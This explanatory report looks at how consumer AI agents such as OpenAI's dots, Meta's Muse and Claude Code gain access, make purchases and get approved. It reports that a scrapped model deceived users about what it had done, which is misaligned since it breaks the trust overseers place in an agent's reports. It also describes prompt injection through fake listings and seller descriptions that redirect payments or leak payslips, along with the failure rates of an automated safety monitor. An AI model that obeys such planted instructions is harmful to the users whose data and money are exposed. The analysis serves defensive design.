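A dot starts with its own Linux computer in the cloud and access to nothing else (Voorhees, *OpenAI's Dots*, 2026). It can eventually connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026).

The everyday jobs OpenAI suggests for dots include watching for flats that match the user's budget and preferences. The timetable below is invented, but dots can have every kind of access it shows.

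| Day | What the dot is doing | Access it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searching public listings | None |
| 3 | Suggesting times for viewings | The user's calendar |
| 5 | Writing to landlords | The user's email |
| 9 | Checking a site that only members can search | A saved login for that site |
| 12 | Collecting proof of income | The Mac that holds the payslips |

On day 3 the user already has six flats to look at, so a request to see their calendar makes sense. On day 1 they would have had to imagine why a dot might want it. By day 12 they have also seen how the dot writes to strangers, which is useful to know before giving it payslips.

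The login on day 9 became possible in December. oaoage's *dots* (2026) explains that a dot can now sign in to websites with details saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's password manager, if the user approves. Adding a Mac takes more effort. Voorhees had to authorise each Mac on that Mac itself, and his dot could use only one at a time. This frustrated him because he wanted to reach two other Macs while working away from home. But the restriction has an advantage, because a thief who got into his ChatGPT account would still need a way into those machines.

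A dot can request access for a narrow purpose and later use it much more broadly. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's description of "proactive research", in which a dot reads connected apps in the background to find ways to help. So a user who connects email for the flat search may later hear from the dot about an unrelated purchase. In one of OpenAI's examples, the dot notices that a TV the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

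Most people would be glad to have the $300. But the mailbox that contains the receipt may also contain letters from a doctor, and the user was thinking only of landlords when they connected it. The dot does this research with read-only tools, which prevent it from deleting or sending anything but don't limit what it can read.

### A rule for writing to landlords

Connecting an account and deciding how the dot may use it are separate steps. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for when ChatGPT may read from a connected account and when it may act there. Users can also write Custom Rules. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), people give dots goals and define what the dots can do on their own.

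In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell sees a big difference between letting an AI find a better internet deal and letting it sign her up with a new provider. A similar rule for the flat search might be: "You can email landlords to arrange viewings. Ask me before you send them documents or apply for a flat."

| Action | Under this rule |
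|---|---|
| Ask a landlord for a viewing on Saturday | Allowed |
| Agree to a new time when the landlord cancels | Allowed |
| Attach a payslip | Ask first |
| Submit an application | Ask first |
| Write "she earns $5,200 a month" in an email | Unclear |
| Pay a $50 application fee | Not mentioned, but dots need approval for purchases anyway |

The fifth row shows a gap in the rule. A sentence in an email isn't a document, but it reveals the same fact as the payslip. "Ask me before you tell anyone what I earn" would cover the payslip, the email and a box on a web form. Naming the information is generally safer than naming the file that contains it.

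A written rule also depends on the model interpreting it as the user intended. OpenAI adds a separate automated check before a dot acts. A user who wants more certainty can keep the dot from sending any email and send its drafts themselves, which means a little more work for every viewing.

Users can set account-wide permission defaults before they connect a particular app. This saves time, but it can mean that they decide what the dot may do in an app before they have any reason to think about it. For example, someone who allows most actions in their first week, when the dot is connected only to a calendar, may find that the same default applies to the email account they connect later.

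### Seeing what the dot is doing

Voorhees's dot had a Recent Activity view that listed its work. According to oaoage, the December update added an overview of what a dot is watching and working on, where users can check results and delete tasks. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) adds that users can pause their dot at any time.

These views are most useful for work that the user has stopped thinking about. After moving into a new flat, a user might notice that the dot still checks listings every morning, and delete the task. They would still need to check whether their email is connected, because deleting the task and withdrawing the access it needed are separate decisions.

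As with Muse, users can trust such a record more than the agent's own account of its work. The day before dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Dots launched with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better aligned.

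The conversation is a poor substitute for such a record. Each user had only one dot, so every job shared one long thread, and Voorhees couldn't search it. To check what they had agreed to on day 5, a user would have had to scroll back through everything since.

### What early users found

Voorhees thought the first requests were very well paced. They felt natural, didn't annoy him, and let him get comfortable with granting more access. An early test by Every, a technology newsletter, went less smoothly, with repeated permission requests and missed messages.

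Both experiences are plausible, because the number of requests depends on what someone asks for and what they have already set up. Voorhees was an experienced user of ChatGPT and Codex. A beginner who has connected nothing may have to find a password and sign in to another service each time, so the same request interrupts them more.

Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer was also impressed after limited testing. His dot turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. To help complete an insurance broker's form, it found his lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. The form needed more than one connector, so an agent that asks for access to each source separately will either interrupt the user often or do less.

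These were short tests by professional technology writers. They show what dots are like to use in the first days, when users are still granting more access, but not whether users remember six months later what they have allowed.

### The training-wheels experiment

The classic evidence for starting users with fewer functions is an experiment by John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers of IBM, reported in *Training Wheels in a User Interface* (1984). They had noticed that beginners with a word processor often opened advanced functions by mistake and couldn't get out, so a person trying to type a letter could lose much of a session.

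Carroll and Carrithers built a version of the program that blocked the functions that led to the most troublesome mistakes. The menus looked the same, but choosing a blocked function produced only a message that it wasn't available. The learner could then go back and try something else. One group of beginners learned on this version and another on the complete program, and both had to type and print a simple letter.

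The group with training wheels learned substantially faster and did better work. They also scored higher on a test of how the system worked, which is more surprising because they had seen less of it. This was probably because they spent their time using the basic functions instead of recovering from mistakes they didn't understand. In a 1987 follow-up, Richard Catrambone and Carroll found that starting with training wheels didn't hold learners back when they moved to the full program.

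This experiment is good evidence for hiding features from beginners, although it was small and concerned one program. Its support for granting access gradually is less direct, because learners took off the training wheels once they had some skill, whereas a dot asks for more access when a task needs it. A request for a payslip on day 12 doesn't show that the user or the dot has become better at handling payslips.

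A dot's mistakes can also be harder to notice. The blocked functions mainly protected learners from confusion, which they would have noticed at once, but a user may not realize that a dot has sent private information to the wrong landlord.

### Asking at the moment of use

Phones provide closer evidence, because their makers have tried both ways of asking for access. Until 2015, Android showed people a list of permissions when they installed an app, and they had to accept all of it or do without the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation. Only 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

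Android then began asking for sensitive permissions while people were using an app, as the iPhone already did. An app now asks for the camera when someone tries to take a picture, and they can refuse and still keep the app. *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) compared early and later requests in an online experiment in which 473 people used mock-up apps. The experiment also varied whether the app explained why it needed access.

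Timing affected people's decisions, but less so when the app gave a reason, and reasons had a stronger effect when they came early. So a dot shouldn't rely on the situation to explain a request. On day 5, even a user who has just picked out six flats could interpret "I'd like to connect your email" in many ways. The dot could instead say "I'd like to email these two landlords, and I'll also be able to read your other messages", which gives the user a specific request to decide on.

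Another weakness of asking at the right moment is that the answer usually covers later moments too. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) studied 131 Android users and found that their willingness to share information depended on what they were doing at the time. A program that took the situation into account predicted their decisions correctly 96.8% of the time. It made about a quarter as many errors as phones that asked once and reused the answer.

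The problem is probably greater for a dot, because it can use one mailbox to find a flat, claim a refund and reply to a bookkeeper, whereas a camera app keeps using the camera for pictures.

### When small permissions add up

The main objection to granting access step by step is that each request can look reasonable while the total risk exceeds what the user would have accepted at once. Suppose someone will tolerate a 5% chance of a serious problem in a year, and each new connector independently adds a 1% chance. Five connectors bring the total to 4.9%, and a sixth brings it to 5.9%. The sixth is no riskier than the first, so the user couldn't tell from that request alone that it exceeds the limit.

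Some permissions are much more dangerous together than separately. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send information out. If an agent has all three, a prompt injection can steal the private data. In the flat search, the dot reads strangers' listings from day 1 and the user's calendar from day 3. Email access on day 5 lets it send information out and read the user's private messages.

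Access to the Mac on day 12 then puts the payslips at risk as well, because a fake listing could contain hidden instructions to email them to a "landlord". The request seems to be about reading a folder, so a user who considers only the new permission will miss the danger, which comes partly from one they granted a week earlier.

Agreeing to a small request can also make people more willing to agree to a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They asked women in California to let a team of men spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. About 22% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days before. Later research found smaller effects on average, and a request from software may not work like one from a person. Still,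 comfort like Voorhees's, which he rightly counts in the dot's favour, could also stop a user from noticing how much they have allowed.

The objection isn't decisive, because people also learn from using an agent. Someone who would have refused on day 1 to let a dot write to landlords may agree on day 5 after seeing six well-chosen flats, and they may be right. A better test is therefore whether they would accept all of the dot's current access if they saw it today, rather than whether they would have accepted it at the start. People who grant access one request at a time are never asked this.

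### Expiry, review and a single summary

Expiry removes access that is no longer needed. Muse offers time-limited permissions, and Android can grant some permissions for a single use. Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months. That rule wouldn't work for a dot, which may read the mailbox every day even if the user has forgotten about it. A dot's permissions should expire when the job ends or when the user hasn't confirmed them for some time.

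But if access to email expires after 30 days, a dot watching an internet bill will miss a price increase in the second month. A sensible compromise is to let the dot read the provider's bills for as long as the job lasts, and to stop it from writing to landlords once the user signs a lease.

Periodic reviews let users reconsider the access they have granted. The iPhone occasionally shows people a map of where an app has tracked them in the background and lets them choose whether to allow it to continue. The map makes the reminder much better than a bare "Keep allowing?", which people may accept by reflex. A dot could likewise report that it opened 212 emails last month and needed nine of them, and offer to read only messages from certain senders.

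A single summary answers the objection most directly because it shows the dot's total access. Apple's Safety Check, also on the iPhone, lists the people and apps with access to a user's information and lets the user withdraw that access in one place. The December overview for dots is organised around jobs, which helps a user find an old flat search but is less suited to showing everything the dot can reach. The ideal summary would include combinations: "I read emails from strangers, I can open the folder with your payslips, and I can send email without asking." This would reveal a problem that four separate requests had hidden.

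It would be better still if the dot needed less access. Keverenge reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses. A dot could then email landlords and receive replies at its own address, so the flat search would no longer require access to the user's mailbox. OpenAI also told Voorhees that it plans to let people have several dots. If each had only the access needed for its own work, a user could give one dot the flat search, then remove that dot and all its permissions after moving in.

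## Shopping agents: choices made by default

An agent with permission to spend money still has most of the shopping decisions to make. A user who types "buy more coffee" hasn't specified which coffee or which shop, so the agent fills in both with defaults. By the time it asks for approval, it has already put a particular bag in the basket.

In the United States, Muse and ChatGPT can now place such an order. Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Ortiz reports that OpenAI's dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched for Pro subscribers in November 2026 and opened to US Plus subscribers on 2 December.

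### One order of coffee

The agent has at least six things to settle:

| Choice | Possible default | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and type | The beans the user bought last time | The last bag was decaf, for a guest |
| Seller | The shop that sold the last bag | Another shop now charges $3 less |
| Price limit | The last price plus 10% | The usual beans now cost more than that |
| Delivery | The cheapest option | The coffee runs out on Thursday and the parcel comes on Monday |
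| Payment method | The card saved in the wallet | The user shares that card with someone else |
| Confirmation | Ask before paying | The user approves without reading |

Suppose the agent finds a bag for $18, including delivery. It uses Link to create a "spend request", which Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* defines as a request to spend a specific amount at a specific seller. The user then approves the total in the Muse chat. Stripe says more than a million businesses accept Link directly. For any other shop, Link issues a single-use card number that works only for the approved purchase.

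Wallet works in a similar way. After the user's face or fingerprint check, the card network issues a payment token that stands in for the real card and has its own number, security code and expiry date (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Neither Muse nor a dot sees the real card details.

A single-use card prevents some mistakes. If the shop adds a $6 handling charge after the user has approved $18, the payment should fail and the agent has to ask again. But the card won't stop the agent from buying decaf by mistake. Only the agent's judgement or the user's glance at the screen can catch that error.

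### Fitting a default to the person

The simplest default is the same for everyone. Asking before every payment is a good example, because a wrong purchase can be expensive and the agent has no data yet on how careful the user is. A fixed default works much worse for choosing a coffee, since no single roast suits everybody.

The agent can instead infer a choice from past behaviour. Link lets people share their purchase history so that an agent can suggest brands they may like. If eight of someone's last ten bags of coffee were the same dark roast, the agent has a reasonable first guess. But the history doesn't record why they bought it. Perhaps it was on offer, or the shop had nothing else.

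The agent's own purchases make this problem worse. If it picks a coffee brand in January and the user accepts because the choice seems minor, the purchase history contains one more purchase of that brand in February. After a year, the user appears to strongly prefer a coffee they never chose. An agent should therefore give more weight to products the user searched for or swapped in than to its own suggestions.

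When the agent isn't confident, it can ask the user. As with LookOut, the threshold for asking depends on how much the user minds mistakes and interruptions. If they would pay $12 to avoid the nuisance of a wrong bag and 60 cents to avoid a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If returns are free and easy, the nuisance might be only $4, which would lower the threshold to 85% and let the agent ask fewer questions.

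### Why people keep the default

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default increased how often people chose it by 0.68 standard deviations on average. If half of people would pick an option when they had to ask for it, an effect this size means roughly three quarters would keep it when it was preselected. Effects varied a lot between studies and were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

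Psychologists give three main reasons why people tend to keep defaults. The first is ease, because approving the suggested coffee takes one tap and finding another takes ten minutes. The second is that people may read a default as a recommendation from someone who knows the subject. The third is that the default becomes the reference point for judging everything else. Once the dark roast is in the basket, a cheaper bag looks like a risky saving, and people tend to give more weight to the possible loss. Jachimowicz and colleagues found stronger effects when a default worked as a recommendation or a reference point, so making it easier to switch probably wouldn't remove the effect.

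A shopping agent combines all three. People use it to save effort, it seems to know their tastes, and it presents a finished basket. People may therefore be even less likely to change its defaults than the defaults in the experiments, but the 2019 analysis predates these agents, so it didn't test this.

A persistent default often does no harm, as when someone gets the coffee they like every month without thinking about it. But they would probably approve a worse choice just as readily. If an approval prompt shows only a total, the user has little basis for saying no. The prompt could help by also showing what has changed and one alternative, such as "Your usual beans, $18, up $3 since October. Another shop has them for $15."

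### How agents choose between sellers

Before an agent can offer that alternative, it has to compare shops properly. Microsoft researchers tested this in a simulated market, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Their advisers included Eric Horvitz, who built LookOut. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

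Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase like this:

utility = value to the customer (0 if any requirement is missing) − price

The right product is assigned a value of twice its average price, so if coffee usually costs $15, the right bag is worth $30 to the customer. The score is this value minus the price paid. Buying the right bag scores 17 at $13 and 12 at $18, while buying a wrong bag at $13 scores −13. Buying the wrong bag therefore lowers the score much more than paying $5 extra for the right one.

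When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to find the matches themselves.

They also accepted offers too quickly. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first offer, but even in its best result it chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

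Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a better one arrives later, and another of the experiments suggests that this happens. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer. A product could reduce the problem by collecting all the offers first and passing them to the model together, in random order.

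Sellers might also seek an advantage from their position in a list. When three businesses were identical, the stronger models chose each position about equally often, but the small model Qwen3-4B picked the last restaurant 57.1% of the time and the last contractor 66.7%. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found larger effects on a mock retail site in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*. Moving a product on the page changed how often agents bought it, and different models favoured different positions. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and prefer those the site endorsed. A shop that wants to steer agents may therefore do better with a "top pick" badge than an advertisement.

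Sellers can also influence agents through the wording of their descriptions. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses add invented awards, fake reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models were vulnerable, and hidden instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Companies have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the exact figures are out of date, but anyone launching a shopping agent can repeat the tests cheaply and should publish the results.

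The product's rules may matter more than the model's tendencies. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) covers a file of shopping instructions that the company Profound says it extracted from Muse. *Meta Muse shortlist rules compress discovery* (Neely, 2026) dates the file to 25 September. Under the file's rules, Muse checks at most three stores on the open web for each request, fills its top five picks from well-known merchants, and drops listings priced far below normal. Profound sells software that tracks how agents treat brands, and warns that the file may have changed.

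These are sensible defaults for avoiding scams, but they would also exclude a new roaster that sells good coffee cheaply to attract its first customers, without the user knowing. It isn't clear how Muse chooses the three stores. "The cheapest of the three shops I checked" would be a more honest message than "the best price I found".

Some sellers are missing from an agent's options because they refuse to deal with agents. Muse can buy from all Shopify stores but not from Amazon (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*). Azhar thinks Amazon refuses because it earns $68 billion a year from advertising, mostly from sponsored listings, and agents don't browse. United Airlines has also said it will block agents from booking tickets. Muse will default to a different seller even for a user who has always bought coffee on Amazon.

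### Who pays the company behind the agent

Meta at first said only that it was exploring ways to earn money from commerce in Muse. By 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg planned to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). He expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Karissa Bell, 2026).

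Azhar considers the fee a serious problem. He buys flights directly from airlines and most hotel rooms through Hotels.com, while Meta has a deal with Expedia. He doubts that Muse would respect his habits when Meta earns money from a different choice. He argues that a butler can't be loyal to two masters and will favor the one who pays. His flights illustrate the conflict better than his hotel rooms, because Hotels.com and Expedia have the same parent company.

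The strength of the temptation depends on the fee. If Meta took 3% of each sale made by shops in its system, it would earn 54 cents on an $18 bag of coffee and nothing if the user bought the same beans for $15 from a roaster outside the system. Meta would have no reason to favour one paying shop over another at the same price, but it would still gain when users bought more, chose more expensive products or avoided shops outside the system. If shops could also pay a higher rate for a better position, the fee would be a form of advertising.

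Meta has a reason to make Muse choose well, because an agent that keeps buying bad or overpriced coffee should lose users to a rival. This pressure works only when users notice the problem, and although they will notice bad coffee, they won't notice a cheaper shop that Muse never mentioned. A fair test for steering would send Muse the same requests with the fee switched on and off, and compare its choices with prices across the whole market.

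The companies have given partial answers. Meta says that it doesn't share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, and Muse has no advertisements. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the system itself won't enforce this promise until Meta releases the version it can't see into. The promise also doesn't rule out Muse steering a purchase, which it could do without passing any data to advertisers.

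OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. It charged merchants a fee for an earlier service, Instant Checkout, which it retired in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the service was prone to errors and that the fee discouraged merchants from joining. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, warns that business models change and argues for a duty of loyalty like the one financial advisers have. Companies would have to disclose who pays them, and outsiders could check whether the agent followed its user's instructions.

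Others want to avoid the conflict. Battelle (2026), in *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, urges people not to use agents like Muse. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues for agents that users control, with capable models that the big platforms don't own and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Azhar already has something close to this, an OpenClaw agent that does much of his research and booking. But OpenClaw takes skill to set up safely, so most people will have to choose between agents from large companies.

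### Who bears the loss

Wagman imagines an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, so the usual grounds for a refund don't apply.

The same gap exists for a bag of coffee. US and EU payment rules mainly protect people from payments they didn't authorise, and other rules protect them from sellers who don't deliver. In outline:

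| What happened | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card | The user loses at most $50 on a credit card, but can lose more on a debit card if they report it late | The bank refunds the payment, and the user normally loses at most €50 |
| The shop sent the wrong bag | The user can dispute a credit card charge | The seller has to put it right |
| The agent ordered the wrong bag and the user approved it | The shop's returns policy applies, plus any protection from the wallet | The user normally has 14 days to return the unopened bag, often paying the postage |
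| The agent booked flights for the wrong weekend | Many tickets allow free cancellation for 24 hours, then the airline's terms apply | The airline's terms apply |

In the US, Regulation E, which covers debit cards, generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of payment to the person who made it, unless the customer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. The rule was written for people, so how it applies to software is uncertain, but someone who connected an agent and approved the basket has a weak claim. A user who disconnects an agent they no longer trust should therefore also tell the bank.

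The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal is more useful, because the buyer needs no reason and nobody has to establish whose mistake it was. But it doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, so it wouldn't help with Wagman's holiday. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for money spent on the wrong coffee.

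Loosemore (2026) reports in *Latest Agentic Score* that four UK digital regulators said in October that existing law applies to AI agents, and in November urged companies to talk to them before launching an agent. Companies therefore can't ignore consumer law, but these statements don't settle who pays for a mistake that the user approved.

For small purchases, a wallet's protections may help the user more than any of these rules. Link covers Muse users for lost or damaged items and price drops, and offers free returns on eligible purchases, so the user can send back the decaf without arguing about whether they or Muse caused the mistake. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's protections, such as those for defective items, but leaves returns to the seller.

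Each Wallet approval also records what the user allowed, which helps the user if the agent buys something else. But if the word "decaf" was on the screen, the record is evidence against the user, even if they approved by reflex.

Shopping agents may not always need approval for every purchase. Link's website already offers users the option to approve a budget and leave the rest to the agent, although Stripe's announcement for Muse describes users approving every total. OpenAI expects that people will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman welcomes this change, arguing that an agent that needs approval for everything is only "a faster checkout button".

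A budget makes it harder to say what the user agreed to. Someone who allows $40 a month for coffee has authorised the spending but not the purchase of any particular bag. A budget could also cause problems under EU rules, which generally require a security check tied to the exact amount and recipient of an online payment. Banks can exempt some payments of up to €30, which could include a bag of coffee.

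Wagman therefore wants the permission itself to include the user's priorities and conditions, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". A dot's Custom Rules can express the same condition, but under Wagman's proposal the seller and the payment company could check it too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates signed records of what a user asked for and approved, but a signature can't show that the agent understood the request.

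When an agent stays within its budget but breaks the user's conditions, Wagman suggests placing the loss on whoever could have prevented it with the least effort or expense. Card companies similarly made businesses that hadn't adopted chip technology pay for certain kinds of fraud, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. If an agent orders decaf for a user who has bought regular coffee for years, its developer could have prevented the mistake most easily. But a new user who asked only for "coffee" could have prevented it by adding one word.

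Fault is harder to assign for a bad holiday booking, because a vague request, a misreading by the model and pressure from the airline's own agent can all contribute. Until companies or lawmakers decide who pays in such cases, users should let agents buy only inexpensive, returnable items without approval.

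## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: what people do with approval prompts

An approval prompt before a payment protects a shopper only if they would notice a bad order and refuse it. Some of the best evidence on whether people do this comes from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

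### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic believes people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

Many users turn off approval prompts entirely, and experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers usage from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run everything without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

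Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work that follows one message from the user.) Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users no longer check every step but watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Watching also becomes harder as agents work for longer. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months.

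### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

Most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A user who approves 93% at random refuses 70 requests, and on average fewer than one of those is harmful. A careful user could have exactly the same approval rate:

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
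| Clicks at random | 0.7 of 10 | 69.3 of 990 | 93% |
| Reads every request | 10 of 10 | 60 of 990 | 93% |

The careful user refuses 60 harmless requests because they want the work done differently. Someone who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99% of requests. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% could therefore mean that users became less attentive, or that Claude Code made fewer bad requests.

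To tell whether people are paying attention or approving out of habit, a company needs to know if they refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones. The random clicker refuses 7% of both, while the careful user refuses all of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. Response times would also help, since nobody can read a long command in half a second. A fall in refusals over time is weaker evidence of habit, because the agent may have improved.

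The most direct way to measure whether users check approval prompts is to plant errors and count how many they catch, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

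Claude Code's users normally refuse about 3% of requests, so the testers were probably paying some attention at first and very little by the end. But the testers had none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful with their own work. The decline may also be partly misleading, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

### Replacing the user with an automated check

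Anthropic has since stopped asking most users to approve every action. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and Team subscribers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a second model reviews actions in the user's place. If that model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

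The automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands in the experiment (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, a very small gain for the effort of answering the prompts.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that an automated check is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11%. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. False alarms matter too, because a check could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, but it would then be useless.

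Data from real use also favour the automated check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose auto mode themselves at that time, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What earlier warnings taught

People ignored prompts long before agents existed, and most ignored Android's old permission lists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on security dialogues, which found that attention falls with repeated exposure, an effect psychologists call habituation.

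Warnings can work, however. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million browser warnings. People clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but no more than about a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fake websites. One likely reason is that the connection warnings often appeared on harmless sites, so people had learned that ignoring them was usually fine. Users learn the same thing from an agent that asks permission for hundreds of harmless actions.

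Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

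Their caution depends on the request. About 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which consumer agents often request first.

### Why Cowork relies on fixed limits

Claude Cowork applies the same kind of agent to work other than programming, as Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains. Many of its users can't judge a request such as this one:

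`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

The command deletes every file ending in ".tmp" in the current folder and its subfolders. If the agent had written `"*"` instead of `"*.tmp"`, the command would delete every file there. A programmer may notice the difference, but most other people can't, even if they read carefully.

Even programmers struggle when a prompt shows a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, people had approved prompts that didn't make the consequences clear. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, including a few of those 31. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

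Anthropic therefore decided that Cowork should depend less on users' judgement and more on limits that always apply. The user chooses a folder, and Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can't access the user's other files. The folder can be read-only, or Cowork can have permission to change files there but not delete them. These limits hold even if the user approves a bad command without understanding it.

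They also turn a technical question into an ordinary one. Someone who has never seen a command line can still decide whether an agent needs their holiday photos. But the choice is useful only if it is narrow. A user who selects their entire Documents folder puts everything in it at risk, and each connector they add extends the agent's access.

Cowork still needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes any file, according to Anthropic's safety guide. That prompt is much better for a beginner than the command above because it describes the consequence and appears less often. Fixed limits can reduce prompts for programmers too. When Anthropic added a similar boundary to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

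### When reviewing a plan helps

Claude Code's Plan Mode lets a user approve the whole plan before work starts, instead of approving every step. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* argues that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether users say no to the right things. Its 248 participants were recruited online and had an average age of 32. An assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill, then carried it out step by step. Three of the six plans had flaws.

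He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could correct each action as the assistant worked, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Three tasks show how differently this turned out:

| Task | Neither | Edit the plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
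| Set and change alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

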